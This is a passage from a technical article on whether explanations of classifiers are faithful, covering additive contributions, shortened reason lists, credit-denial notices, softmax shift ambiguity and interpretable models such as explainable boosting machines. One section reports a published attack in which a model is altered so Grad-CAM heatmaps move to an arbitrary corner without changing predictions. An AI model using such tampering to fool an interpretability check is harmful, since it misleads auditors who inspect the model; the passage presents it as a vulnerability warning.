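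Guide Labs has a commercial interest in this definition. Its co-founder and chief executive is the paper's last author, and *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024) presents models built to be interpretable as the company's alternative to reverse engineering. Several of the conditions also suit the company's design, in which a layer of concepts whose contributions add up gives nativeness and exact agreement, and training on text with hidden words gives validity. This is a reason for outsiders to test the company's models against the conditions, though it doesn't make the conditions wrong.

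The published criticism concerns the model more than the definition. *Steerling-8B*, a forum comment written before the August paper, objects that training a model towards labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without giving those concepts any causal effect on its decisions. The additive design partly addresses this objection, because everything in the concept layer enters the score. The labels may still be wrong, however, and only a test of the interpretation condition can settle whether they are.

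More generally, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation is supposed to claim, which altered inputs count as tests of the claim, and how to combine the results. Suppose the flu classifier responds to "fever" in either of two fields, and a patient has "fever" in both. An explanation that names only one field is accurate if it means that this field was enough for the prediction, but inaccurate if it means that the prediction depended on this field. The five conditions leave similar choices to the user, who must pick the set of changes, the tolerance and the coverage threshold. A claim that a model "is faithful" therefore has little meaning until its makers state those settings.

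Even when faithfulness is completely specified, it is still hard to measure in large models. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe a language model's decision-making directly and must rely on substitutes with different assumptions.

### From an exact sum to a faithful explanation

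The case for classifiers like the letter sorter can be written as a short argument:

1. The explanation lists the terms that the classifier added.
2. The class score is the sum of those terms.
3. Nothing else enters the score.
4. Therefore, the explanation is faithful.

Anyone with access to the program can check that the printed terms are the ones it added. They can also check the sum if the list includes the starting score. The claim that nothing else contributed to the score is true only of the final addition, because whatever determined the size of each term also affected the score.

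In its last step, a typical neural network multiplies several thousand internal numbers by weights and adds the products to get each class score. A list of those products would contain exactly the terms that the network added, so by the argument above, every such network already has a faithful explanation in a sense. But that explanation covers only the last step and doesn't refer to any of the words in the letter.

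For the argument to support a conclusion about words, each term must also depend only on the feature named beside it. Suppose a programmer changes the sorter so that "refund" adds 2.0 to Returns when "late" is also present and 0.5 when it is not. The list for the original letter stays the same, with 2.0 for "refund" and 0.5 for "late". But deleting "late" now lowers the score from 2.5 to 0.5, a drop four times the 0.5 listed for that word.

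A defender can reply in two ways. The first is to require each term to depend on a single feature, which restores the missing premise but rules out many models. The second is to limit the claim. Madsen and colleagues distinguish between changing a word in the input and changing a concept's value inside the model. Their concept contributions exactly predict the effect of changing the concept's value, and they use a separate attribution for the effect of removing words. This reply works as long as users know which change the numbers refer to. A clerk who reads "refund: 2.0" will probably think it refers to the letter rather than to a value inside the model.

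Even when each term depends on one feature, the name beside it may mislead, as "refund" does when the customer says that no refund is needed. The arithmetic is still correct, and the fault is in the label. A label for a word is easy to fix, since the program can print "contains the word 'refund'". But if the feature is a concept that a network has learned, someone has to find out what the concept responds to, and having an exact sum doesn't help with that.

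The argument holds when the explanation of a class score is a complete list of accurately named terms, each depending on one feature. It may not hold for the lists people see in practice, which are often shorter.

### What a shortened list leaves out

Suppose the company expands its sorter's vocabulary to several hundred words, and a long letter contains fifteen of them. The program prints only the three largest contributions to the margin of Returns over Delivery.

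| | Returns minus Delivery |
|---|---|
| "refund" | +2.0 |
| "faulty" | +1.2 |
| "late" | −1.0 |
| Total of the three printed words | +2.2 |
| Twelve other words, −0.2 each | −2.4 |
| Difference in starting scores | −0.5 |
| Margin | −0.7 |

Delivery is about twice as probable as Returns, but a reader would conclude from the printed numbers that Returns is about nine times as probable as Delivery, because exp(2.2) is 9.0. Each printed number is correct, but they leave out the twelve small words, perhaps "driver" and "doorstep", and the starting scores, which together reverse the result.

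A coverage threshold may not catch this, because a list can include more than half of the evidence and still point to the wrong class. Here the absolute values of all the items sum to 7.1, and the three printed words make up 4.2 of that, or 59%. Dividing the printed total by the margin is no better, since 2.2 divided by −0.7 is not a meaningful share.

A short list is safe if the printed total is larger than the combined size of everything left out, because the missing items then cannot reverse the margin. Here the printed total is 2.2 and the missing items have a combined size of 2.9, so this rule doesn't guarantee that the list is safe. Even if the program also printed the starting scores, it would have to list eleven of the twelve small words to meet the rule.

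Printing the remainder takes much less space than listing every word. Two more lines, "twelve other words: −2.4" and "starting scores: −0.5", let the reader recover the margin exactly. The remainder can still hide contributions that cancel, since six words at +0.9 and six at −0.9 add up to zero. Printing the positive and negative totals separately reveals this and keeps the list short.

American lenders must give a shortened list of reasons when they refuse credit. The notice to the applicant must state the principal reasons, and under the official interpretation of the rule, these must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing those reasons. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant and switches the factors from the reference's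 values to the applicant's, one at a time. It averages each factor's effect over every possible order and names the factors with the largest averages.

In their example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The procedure assigns the whole 4 to whichever of the two interacting factors it switches second, so each averages 2. A notice with room for two reasons will therefore name late payments and inquiries. Yet fixing just one of the interacting pair would take 4 off the score, while removing the late payments would take off 3 and removing the inquiries 2.5. For an applicant 3.5 above the cut-off, removing the late payments would not be enough for approval. Correcting a mistaken credit-use figure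 would be enough, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to check that figure.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone is only a partial remedy. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, correcting one when both are bad leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking would credit neither. Which list is better depends on the purpose of the notice. If the notice is meant to help applicants find errors and improve their position, there is a good case against the averaged ranking here. The averaged ranking does suit a notice meant to divide responsibility for the score without counting a joint effect twice.

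A lender also has to choose the reference applicant. Shanklin and colleagues favour one close to the approval boundary, because the applicant wants to know where they fell short of approval. The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure allows this, but their example used a reference applicant with favourable values on every factor. Comparing someone with an excellent applicant may emphasise shortcomings that most approved applicants share.

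### Right about the model, wrong about the world

A faithful explanation describes the model, including its mistakes. The naive Bayes list, for example, showed the same fever twice because the model counted it twice. If the company trained its sorter on misfiled letters, the contributions would still be exact, and an engineer looking for the fault could use them to see which words the sorter had learned to rely on from those letters.

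Jacovi and Goldberg advise against scoring explanations by how well they match the features that people marked as important, because people mark what the model ought to have used. A method that always returned those features would score well but would be useless for explaining an error.

A method can also give a false account of the model while reproducing its output. Potyka and colleagues describe a credit model that has learned to give everyone in one ethnic group a low score. In the data, most members of that group have low incomes, so a simple substitute model that uses only income predicts the credit model's output well. The substitute's explanation lists income and omits ethnicity, so an auditor who relied on it would conclude that a biased model was fair.

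The reverse error is to credit a feature that the model never reads. Sarpong and Commey describe two ways to calculate a model's output when only some of the features are known. One fills in the unknown features with reference values. The other averages the output over cases in the data that share the known features. The two methods give different Shapley values whenever the features are related. Suppose a flu program reads only the first of two fever fields, and the second is always a copy of the first. Under the averaging method, the two fields share the credit equally because the copy is as informative as the original. This is a reasonable measure of what each field reveals about the patient, but it describes the program wrongly, because changing the second field would have no effect on the output.

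### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Many models often predict about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect in 2001. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the set of such models as those whose loss, a measure of prediction error, is within a relative tolerance ε of the best model's loss. If the best model has a loss of 0.20 and ε is 5%, the set contains every model with a loss of up to 0.21.

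Two models in the set may make different predictions for the same person, or the same prediction from different evidence. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the second case decision-basis multiplicity. Some researchers treat different reasons for the same prediction as a sign that the explanations are unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this view to an assumption behind many tests, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If that is true, a method that explains two such models differently must be wrong about at least one of them. Jacovi and Goldberg stated the assumption so that others could examine it, and left open whether it is valid.

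Two models can make the same predictions and still need different explanations, as the two fever fields show. A logistic regression that relies only on the first field and one that relies only on the second make the same prediction for every patient as long as the fields match, but a faithful explanation names a different field for each model. If a clerk leaves the second field blank for a feverish patient, the first model gives a probability of flu of 0.18 and the second gives 0.04. A method that gave both models the same explanation would therefore have been unfaithful.

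The assumption is more reasonable for models that give the same output on every input, including inputs that never occur in the data. Even then, two models may take different steps. One could add 2.0 for "refund" while another adds 3.0 and then subtracts 1.0. Some theorists require an explanation method to treat two such models alike, a property that Sarpong and Commey list as implementation invariance. This requirement makes sense for explanations of how the output depends on the input, but not for explanations of the steps.

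When equally accurate models rely on different evidence, it is harder to justify treating one model's evidence as the explanation for the outcome itself. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) takes it as established that equally accurate models of gene activity differ in which genes they treat as important. A list of genes from one of them may be a faithful account of that model, but a biologist who reads it as a list of the genes behind a disease is drawing a conclusion that depends on which model training happened to produce.

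A refused borrower is in a different position because the lender used one particular model. That model's reasons are the reasons for the refusal, and the notice should report them even if another model would have had different ones. The other model raises doubts about the lender's choice, especially if it would have approved the loan. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) borrows the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for this situation. A more faithful explanation cannot resolve it, because the borrower's complaint is about the choice of model.

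Madsen and colleagues propose to reduce the problem by fixing the terms of the explanation before training. Every model their procedure produces uses the same list of concepts, the same representation of a missing word and the same additive form. This makes explanations from different training runs easier to compare, but they may still disagree because each run learns its own parameters and may rely on different concepts from the list.

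Another response is to combine the explanations from many good models and report the spread. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* cautions that researchers should first check whether the explanations cluster around a single explanation. If half the flu models read the first fever field and half read the second, the average explanation gives each field half the credit, although none of the models splits it that way.

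## Why the evidence for one class depends on the others

If two flu models read different fever fields, a clerk can tell them apart by leaving one field blank and comparing the predictions. There may be no such test for a classifier that ends in a softmax, because a programmer can change the contributions in its class scores, and even reverse their signs, without changing the probabilities for any input.

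### A shift that cancels

Let g(x) be any function of the input x, and add it to every class score. The probability of class k becomes

exp(z_k + g) / [exp(z_1 + g) + … + exp(z_K + g)]

Since exp(z + g) equals exp(z) × exp(g), the factor exp(g) appears in every term of the numerator and denominator and cancels, leaving the probability unchanged. The function g can vary between inputs, as long as it is the same for every class. A constant g would change only the starting scores, but a g that depends on whether the letter contains "late" also changes the contributions of "late".

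In the letter sorter, "late" raises the Returns score but makes Returns less probable, because it adds more to the Delivery score. Suppose a programmer subtracts 1.0 from each of the three contributions of "late".

| | Billing | Delivery | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| "late" adds, before the change | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| "late" adds, after the change | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Class score, before | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
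| Class score, after | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Probability, before and after | 0.145 | 0.323 | 0.532 |

The sorter gives every letter the same probabilities as before, but its explanation of the Returns score now lists "late" as evidence against Returns. If the programmer had added 10 to each contribution instead, "late" would have become the strongest evidence for all three classes.

The margin of Returns over Delivery is 0.5 in both versions, the sum of −0.5 from the starting scores, +2.0 from "refund" and −1.0 from "late". A margin is the log odds between two classes, so the predictions determine every margin. They determine nothing else about the scores, because adding the same amount to every class's score leaves all the margins unchanged.

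Training may not determine the common amount either. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) shows that the slope of this loss with respect to each class score is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These slopes sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent leaves the average of a word's three contributions at its initial value, which is often random. A penalty on squared weights pulls that average to zero. With the margins in the table, this would give "late" contributions of −0.67, +0.83 and −0.17. The sign of a contribution can therefore depend on a penalty that engineers added for other reasons.

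The proof requires the shift to be the same for every score when the scores reach the softmax. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) points out that some models first pass each score z through a function that limits its size, s × tanh(z/s). With s = 2, this function reduces the margin of Returns over Delivery from 0.5 to 0.17. Adding 1.0 to every score before applying the function reduces the margin further, to 0.07, and changes the probabilities. Adding the same number to every score after applying the function still leaves the probabilities unchanged.

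### Six sets of curves with the same predictions

A continuous feature, such as age, has a curve of contributions for each class. *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2019) studied how people read these curves. With two classes, one curve per feature is enough, and the natural reading, that the probability rises and jumps where the curve does, is correct. With three or more classes, a class's score can rise while its probability falls.

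The paper illustrates this with six models of a toy problem with one feature and three classes, A, B and C. All six make identical predictions. As the feature increases, A becomes more probable and B and C become less probable. But the curves for all three classes rise in the first model and fall in the second. In the others, some rise while others fall, two fall before all three rise, all have a large drop in the middle, or all oscillate. In the third model the curves for A and B rise, so an expert would probably conclude from them that B becomes more probable, when it becomes less probable.

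Zhang and colleagues proposed two axioms for curves that people can read one at a time. Monotonicity requires each curve to rise and fall with the average log probability of its class among cases that share the same value of the feature. Smoothness requires the curves to have no unnecessary jumps, so among all sets of curves that give the same predictions, it requires the set with the smallest total of squared slopes and jumps.

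Their post-processing method uses the freedom to shift scores to find better curves. For each feature, it works through the values one at a time:

1. It finds the slope of each class's curve and the average slope of each class's log probability.
2. It subtracts the mean of the curve slopes from every class, which makes the sum of their squares as small as possible.
3. If a curve now slopes the wrong way, it changes the subtracted amount just enough to make that slope zero.
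4. It adds up the corrected slopes along the feature to produce the new curves.

The slope of a class's log probability is the slope of its score minus an amount common to all classes, so both slopes rank the classes in the same order. Subtracting a single amount from every score slope can therefore always make the result positive for classes that become more probable and negative for those that become less probable.

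For the word "late", the step from absent to present replaces the slope. The steps for the three classes are 0.0, 1.5 and 0.5. The second stage subtracts their mean, 0.67, which gives −0.67, +0.83 and −0.17. Suppose that most of the company's letters are about bills, and that adding "late" would change the log probabilities by −0.3, +1.2 and +0.2 on average. The second stage then gives Returns the wrong sign, −0.17 when the average change is +0.2. The method subtracts 0.5 instead of 0.67, which leaves −0.5, +1.0 and 0.0.

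This example shows two limits of the method. First, the two axioms can conflict. Smoothness alone would have kept −0.17 for Returns, but the method gives priority to monotonicity. Second, the corrected list shows no effect on Returns, although the word makes Returns more probable on average and less probable in the letter that contains "refund". The curves describe average behaviour, so a clerk handling one letter may need a different answer.

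Zhang and colleagues tested the method on records of all live births in the United States in 2011, nearly four million in total. The 12 classes were survival, ten leading causes of death and all other causes. The usual display for an additive model with several classes subtracts the curve of a base class, here "alive", from the others. In that display, the curves for all 11 causes of death fell as birthweight rose towards 3,000 grams. A medical expert found this misleading and asked why the risk did not differ more by cause.

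After post-processing, the patterns differed by cause of death. Low birthweight raised the probability of death from respiratory distress and from complications of preterm birth, but barely raised the probability of sudden unexpected death. The probability of death from congenital malformations peaked at about 1.5 kilograms, and the probability of accidental death was lower for the smallest babies. Medical experts confirmed that these patterns agreed with what they knew.

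The first display correctly showed the log odds of each cause against survival. If the probability of accidental death halves for very small babies while the probability of survival falls to a quarter of its value, the ratio of the two doubles. The curve therefore rises even though a smaller share of these babies die in accidents.

### Heatmaps that a programmer can move

Many explanations of image classifiers use the logit gradient, the slope of one class score with respect to each pixel. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, applied the softmax argument to these gradients. Adding any function g of the image to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it adds the gradient of g to every class's gradient. They concluded that a single class score and its gradient mean nothing on their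 own.

In ordinary networks, however, these gradients often pick out the object, and Srinivas and Fleuret asked why. They noted that exp(z_k) can be treated as the joint probability of an image and class k, up to a constant factor. The gradient then shows which changes would make the image more typical of its class, rather than what distinguishes that class from other classes. They suspected that gradients look sensible when this implicit model of images resembles the real data.

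To test the idea, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. In one version, a training penalty brought the implicit model closer to the data, and in another, a penalty pushed it away. They then deleted the pixels that each network's gradients ranked as least relevant and measured the loss of accuracy. Gradients from the closer version identified unimportant pixels better, and those from the version pushed away did worst. However, the closer version was less accurate than the ordinary network, at 72.2% compared with 78.0%.

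In a second test, gradients from the closer version identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. This supports the hypothesis but also suggests that the gradients partly reflected images in general rather than the network under study. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid tools based on logit gradients.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, showed how easily someone could exploit this freedom. They applied Grad-CAM to VGG19, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. Grad-CAM makes a heatmap by weighting the network's internal feature maps by the average slope of a class score and adding them. Lerma and Lucas summed the activations in the top-left position of VGG19's last pooling layer, multiplied the total by 10 and added the result to every class score.

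The probabilities stayed the same, but the heatmap for "soccer ball" moved from the ball to the top-left corner. The heatmaps for a maze and a dog moved there too. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not move. Further training would not remove the alteration, because the loss does not depend on the added amount. Lerma and Lucas warn that anyone with access to a model repository could make such a change, and that it would be hard to notice.

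The altered heatmap correctly shows that the network's score for "soccer ball" depends on the corner, but it misrepresents why the network chose "soccer ball" over the other classes. The horse recogniser had a different fault. It relied on a copyright tag, and a heatmap highlighting the tag exposes that defect in the model.

The same freedom can make training networks with explanations less effective. For example, an engineer may penalise a network whenever the heatmap for an object covers the background. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) points out that this penalty is less effective because a heatmap of a single score can change without affecting the predictions. The paper's alternative, ContrastiveCAMs, explains why the model favours one class over a competitor.

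### When a feature raises a probability

For small changes, there is an exact rule that connects contributions to probabilities. *ECSEL* states it for its own formulas, but it holds for any softmax classifier whose scores have slopes:

change in P(k) ≈ P(k) × [change in z_k − average change]

The average change is the sum of P(r) × (change in z_r) over all classes r, including k. A small change in a feature therefore raises the probability of a class only if its effect on that class's score exceeds the probability-weighted average of its effects on all the scores. Adding g to every score raises both terms in the bracket by the same amount, so their difference stays the same.

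The rule can be misleading when a whole word is added. For a letter that contains "refund" but not "late", the probabilities of Billing, Delivery and Returns are 0.269, 0.133 and 0.598. The weighted average effect of "late" is 0.269 × 0 + 0.133 × 1.5 + 0.598 × 0.5, or about 0.499. Its effect on Returns is 0.5, almost the same as the average, so a tiny amount of "late" would leave the probability of Returns almost unchanged. But adding more of the word makes Delivery more probable, which raises the average. With the full word present, the probabilities are 0.145, 0.323 and 0.532, and the average effect is 0.750. The effect on Returns is now clearly below the average, and the probability of Returns has fallen from 0.598 to 0.532.

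For a change of any size, the exact comparison uses exponentials. The probability of Returns is multiplied by exp(0.5) and divided by the weighted average of exp(0), exp(1.5) and exp(0.5), with the original probabilities as weights. The probability is therefore multiplied by 1.649/1.852, or about 0.89, and falls from 0.598 to 0.532.

### What each remedy loses

The main remedies all remove the arbitrary shift, but they differ in what they compare a class with. In the table below, the weighted contrast compares Returns with an average of the other classes that gives more weight to the more probable ones.

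| Quantity explained | "refund" | "late" |
|---|---|---|
| Returns score | +2.00 | +0.50 |
| Centred Returns score | +1.00 | −0.17 |
| Returns minus Delivery | +2.00 | −1.00 |
| Weighted contrast for Returns | +1.69 | −0.53 |

Centring subtracts a feature's average contribution over all classes. It gives one list per class, and the contributions still add up, but every class counts equally in the average, however improbable it is. Suppose the company adds a fourth class, Advertising, to which "late" contributes −3.0. Even if the sorter never gives Advertising a probability above one in a million, the average contribution of "late" falls from 0.67 to −0.25, and its centred contribution to Returns rises from −0.17 to +0.75.

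Explaining the margin between two classes avoids this problem, because the calculation uses only those two. The contributions add up exactly and are in units of log odds. However, each list compares the class with only one other, and the sign of "late" depends on which one. Margins also leave out evidence that the two classes share, such as the features that distinguish both beagles and foxhounds from bicycles.

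The weighted contrast compares the chosen class with every other class. Wang and Wang (2022) proposed it in *Why Not Other Classes?* and proved that, for gradient methods, it is equivalent to explaining the softmax probability. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) gives a matching result for Grad-CAM, in which the heatmap for a probability is a weighted sum of the differences between the chosen class's heatmap and each other class's heatmap.

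In one of Wang and Wang's examples, a network given an image of a black-footed albatross assigned that class a probability of 0.221 and northern fulmar 0.731. Blurring the regions that ordinary Grad-CAM marked as evidence against "albatross" should have raised the albatross probability, but it fell below 0.05. Blurring the regions that the weighted version marked as evidence against "albatross" raised it to 0.835.

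*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* repeated the experiments and found similar numbers, although its heatmaps looked different from the originals. For bird images with a strong second-place class, the top class had 71% of the top two classes' combined probability. Keeping only the regions that ordinary Grad-CAM marked as supporting the top class raised this to 75%, while keeping those marked by the weighted contrastive version raised it to 86%. This measure suits a method designed to separate close rivals, so the result does not show that weighted contrast is better for every purpose. In the same study, subtracting an equal average of the other classes gave heatmaps almost identical to the ordinary ones, while subtracting only the strongest rival gave the top two classes opposite heatmaps.

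Explaining a probability directly has two drawbacks. The effects of separate words don't generally add up, because each depends on the other words in the letter. The slopes of the probability also shrink when the model is confident, since they contain the factor P × (1 − P), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.001 at 0.999. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) explains scores instead of probabilities partly for this reason, and acknowledges that its method misses components of a language model that suppress candidate words as a result.

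Dividing the slopes by P × (1 − P) avoids the shrinkage and gives the weighted contrast, which is the slope of the log odds of the class against all the others. Lerma and Lucas also tried the logarithm of the probability and found that Grad-CAM's heatmaps hardly changed. This is expected, because for a given image the gradients of the probability and its logarithm differ only by a constant factor. No rescaling removes the weights' dependence on the case. For example, a word's weighted contrast for Returns can change when another word makes Delivery more probable.

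An explanation can include every class and still be additive. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) represents each feature's contribution as an arrow in a space of log ratios between the class probabilities. The arrows add up to the prediction, and with three classes they can be drawn in two dimensions. With a thousand classes, each arrow has 999 coordinates, so someone has to choose which comparisons to show.

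Tests of existing methods don't settle which quantity to explain. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that Grad-CAM and related methods tended to do better with probabilities, while methods that add up gradients along a path did better with class scores. Results for simple gradient methods varied. According to the paper, researchers often leave this choice unclear. Wang and Wang had already made the same complaint about popular software. For a question about two classes, the margin seems the safest default, because it is exact and the user can see which classes it compares.

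### Why separate sigmoids escape

When each class has a separate sigmoid, shifting every class's score by the same amount changes the probabilities. Subtracting 1.0 from the contribution of "late" to every class would lower the Returns score from 2.5 to 1.5 and its probability from 0.924 to 0.818. Each score is the log odds that its label applies, so the predicted probability determines the score completely. A positive contribution to a label's score raises that label's probability, regardless of the other classes' scores.

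Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, used this property to improve heatmaps. They copied the last part of a trained image classifier, gave the copy sigmoid outputs and trained only the copy. The original softmax still determines the class, but the heatmap comes from the copy. They measured how far the class's score falls when only the highlighted parts of the image remain. With ordinary class activation maps on a bird dataset, the average drop shrank from 44% to 14% for a ResNet-50. Across 20 comparisons on birds and cars, results improved in 17 and got worse in three.

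The copy and the softmax part share the same internal features but have different weights, and only the softmax part determines the class. A better heatmap from the copy is therefore not necessarily a more faithful explanation of the original decision. For example, the copy's heatmap may highlight the bird in a picture even if the softmax part's decision depended on the branch behind it.

A classifier that uses sigmoids from the start does not have this problem. But if the company has to put each letter in one tray and picks the label with the highest score, the choice depends on margins again.

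### Ambiguities within a single score

Even when the predictions determine a class score, they may not determine how it splits into terms. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, describe several ways the split can vary. The simplest is to add a constant to one feature's curve and subtract it from another's, which leaves every total the same. Designers usually prevent this by making each curve average zero over the data and moving the remainder into the starting score.

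Terms for pairs of features create more ways to divide the same evidence among terms. A pair term could contain all of the sorter's evidence for Returns, adding 2.0 for "refund" alone, 0.5 for "late" alone and 2.5 for both, while the single-word terms add nothing. The usual remedy is to require each pair term to average zero over each of its features, so that it contains only what the single-feature terms cannot express.

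Neither rule helps when features carry overlapping information. Statisticians call it concurvity when a combination of curves for other features can imitate one feature's curve. Zhang, Martinelli and John give an example with seven features, three of which directly affect the outcome. One of these, X5, is roughly the square of another feature, X3. A model with the three correct features had an average error of 0.528, and a model with X3 in place of X5 had an error of 0.539. The difference is within the variation between training runs, so accuracy alone gives little reason to prefer the correct explanation.

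Some designers add a training penalty that discourages correlated curves. Zhang, Martinelli and John strengthened this penalty until the curves for two related features were much less correlated. The curves still depended on each other nonlinearly, and it was still hard to tell what each feature contributed.

Swapping X3 for X5 produces a different model, whereas a softmax shift does not. An experiment can therefore show which feature each model uses, as with the two fever fields, but not which feature affects the outcome in the world. To find that out, Zhang, Martinelli and John recommend giving domain experts several well-performing models to compare instead of a single list.

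## Classifiers built to show the evidence they use

Domain experts can compare several models only if they can read them, and the readable classifiers described so far are rather limited. Logistic regression, for example, gives each numerical feature a single weight, so ten extra years of age change the score by the same amount at 20 as at 80. Researchers have since built classifiers that fit more complicated patterns and still list the contributions to every score. Depending on the design, the listed items are columns of a table, named concepts, regions of a photograph or sentences written by a language model. The designs also differ in what a reader can safely conclude from the list.

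### Boosting one feature at a time

An explainable boosting machine replaces each weight with a curve. It is a generalized additive model, a type that the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced in the 1980s. The score of class k is

z_k = b_k + f_1k(x_1) + f_2k(x_2) + …

where b_k is the starting score and f_jk is the curve for feature j in class k. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, published the first implementation as part of a free software package from Microsoft.

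Boosting builds a model out of many small corrections. The version that Zhang and colleagues wrote for several classes works as follows:

1. Every curve starts flat at zero.
2. For each training case and each class, the program calculates a residual, which is 1 for the correct class or 0 for any other, minus the predicted probability.
3. It takes one feature and fits small decision trees that predict the residuals from that feature alone.
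4. It adds a small fraction of the trees' output to that feature's curves.
5. It recalculates the residuals, moves on to the next feature, and keeps going round for up to 5,000 rounds.

Suppose that ten of the mail company's old letters contain "refund" and six of them belong in Returns. Before training, each of the three classes has a probability of 1/3, so the residual for Returns is 2/3 for six of the letters and −1/3 for the other four. With K classes and residuals r, the size of the step is

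(K − 1)/K × (sum of r) / (sum of |r| × (1 − |r|))

which is 0.8 here. The program then multiplies this by a learning rate of 0.01, so the first visit to "refund" adds only 0.008 to its Returns score.

The tiny steps help when features overlap. If a form has two identical fever fields, each round gives the first a small step and then the second a step almost as large. After thousands of rounds they share the evidence almost equally, and according to Nori and colleagues, the order of the features does not matter. The equal split is still a convention, as it is in a penalised logistic regression.

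The program stores each curve as a lookup table that divides a feature's range into bins and holds one number per class for each bin. In a three-class example from InterpretML's *EBM Internals*, one row contains −0.66, 1.57 and −1.00. To score a new case, the program finds one row per feature and adds up the numbers for each class. The numbers it adds are the explanation. Keeping the terms separate makes training slower, but scoring is very fast.

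A reader can also inspect the whole curve for a feature, which shows changes that a single weight would hide. Zhang and colleagues show the curve for age in a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia. The risk is flat from 18 to 50, rises slowly until 67 and then climbs quickly until about 90. It also jumps slightly at 67, soon after the usual retirement age, and again at 85, then drops at about 100. The researchers describe the last two changes as surprising, and a doctor who sees them can ask whether they reflect the patients or a quirk in the data.

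Curves for single features cannot represent the modified letter sorter, in which "refund" adds 2.0 to Returns if "late" is also present and 0.5 if it isn't. An explainable boosting machine can represent it by adding a term for the pair. "Refund" and "late" then contribute 0.5 each, and the pair contributes another 1.5. Deleting "late" removes its own 0.5 and the pair's 1.5, so the score falls from 2.5 to 0.5, as the listed contributions predict. An algorithm called FAST selects the pairs, according to *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025).

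InterpretML includes terms for pairs of features by default, and users can add terms for three or more. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that the charts of the whole model do not display these larger terms. If a user adds them, the standard charts leave out some of the evidence the model uses.

When all the terms are shown, readers can use the curves to predict exactly how a class score will respond to a change in any feature. This exactness applies to the model's arithmetic, but the shape of a curve can be unreliable where data are scarce, and the drop at age 100 may be based on very few patients. The usual way to measure this uncertainty is to retrain the model on many resampled datasets, which takes a lot of computation. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) proposes a less computationally demanding method that changes training so that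 each curve is an average of its trees instead of their sum.

### Weights that change with the input

An explainable boosting machine can use a combination of five features only if someone adds a term for it, whereas an ordinary neural network can learn such combinations freely. The interpretable mesomorphic network, which generates new weights for every input x, tries to keep that freedom and still produce a list. Its score for class k is

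z_k = w_k0(x) + w_k1(x) × x_1 + w_k2(x) × x_2 + …

Self-explaining networks, which David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola proposed in 2018, have the same form but can apply the weights to learned concepts instead of raw features.

In both designs, the contributions add up exactly to the score, but this guarantees very little about how the score depends on each feature, because every weight can depend on every feature. Suppose the true score is x1 times x2. The network can give x1 a weight equal to x2 and give x2 a weight of zero. At x1 = 2 and x2 = 3, the listed contributions are then 6 for x1 and 0 for x2, even though setting x2 to zero would reduce the score from 6 to 0.

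Other lists also add up to 6. The last three columns below show the score each list predicts after a change, if its weights stay fixed. The true score is zero in all three cases.

| Way of writing the score | Starting score | x1 | x2 | Predicted if x1 = 0 | Predicted if x2 = 0 | Predicted if both = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All credit to x1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| All credit to x2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
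| All in the starting score | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Weights equal to the slopes | −6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | −6 |

Each row is wrong at least once, and no other choice of weights would get all three right, because the score comes from the two features together and a list with one line per feature cannot show that. The last row is still the most useful, since it is right about either feature alone and nearly right about small changes to both.

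Nothing in ordinary training steers the network towards that row. The original version also penalises the total size of the weights to produce short lists. Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, argue that this makes the problem worse. In their example the true score is x1 + 3 × x2, which is 14 at x1 = 2 and x2 = 4, and the network could reach 14 with weights of 7 and 0 instead of 1 and 3. The penalty would not favour 7 and 0, because 7 is more than 1 + 3. But it would favour a weight of 3.5 on x2 alone, which also gives 14, over both. In general, the penalty is smallest when the whole score is put on the feature with the largest value, or in the starting score if every value is smaller than 1.

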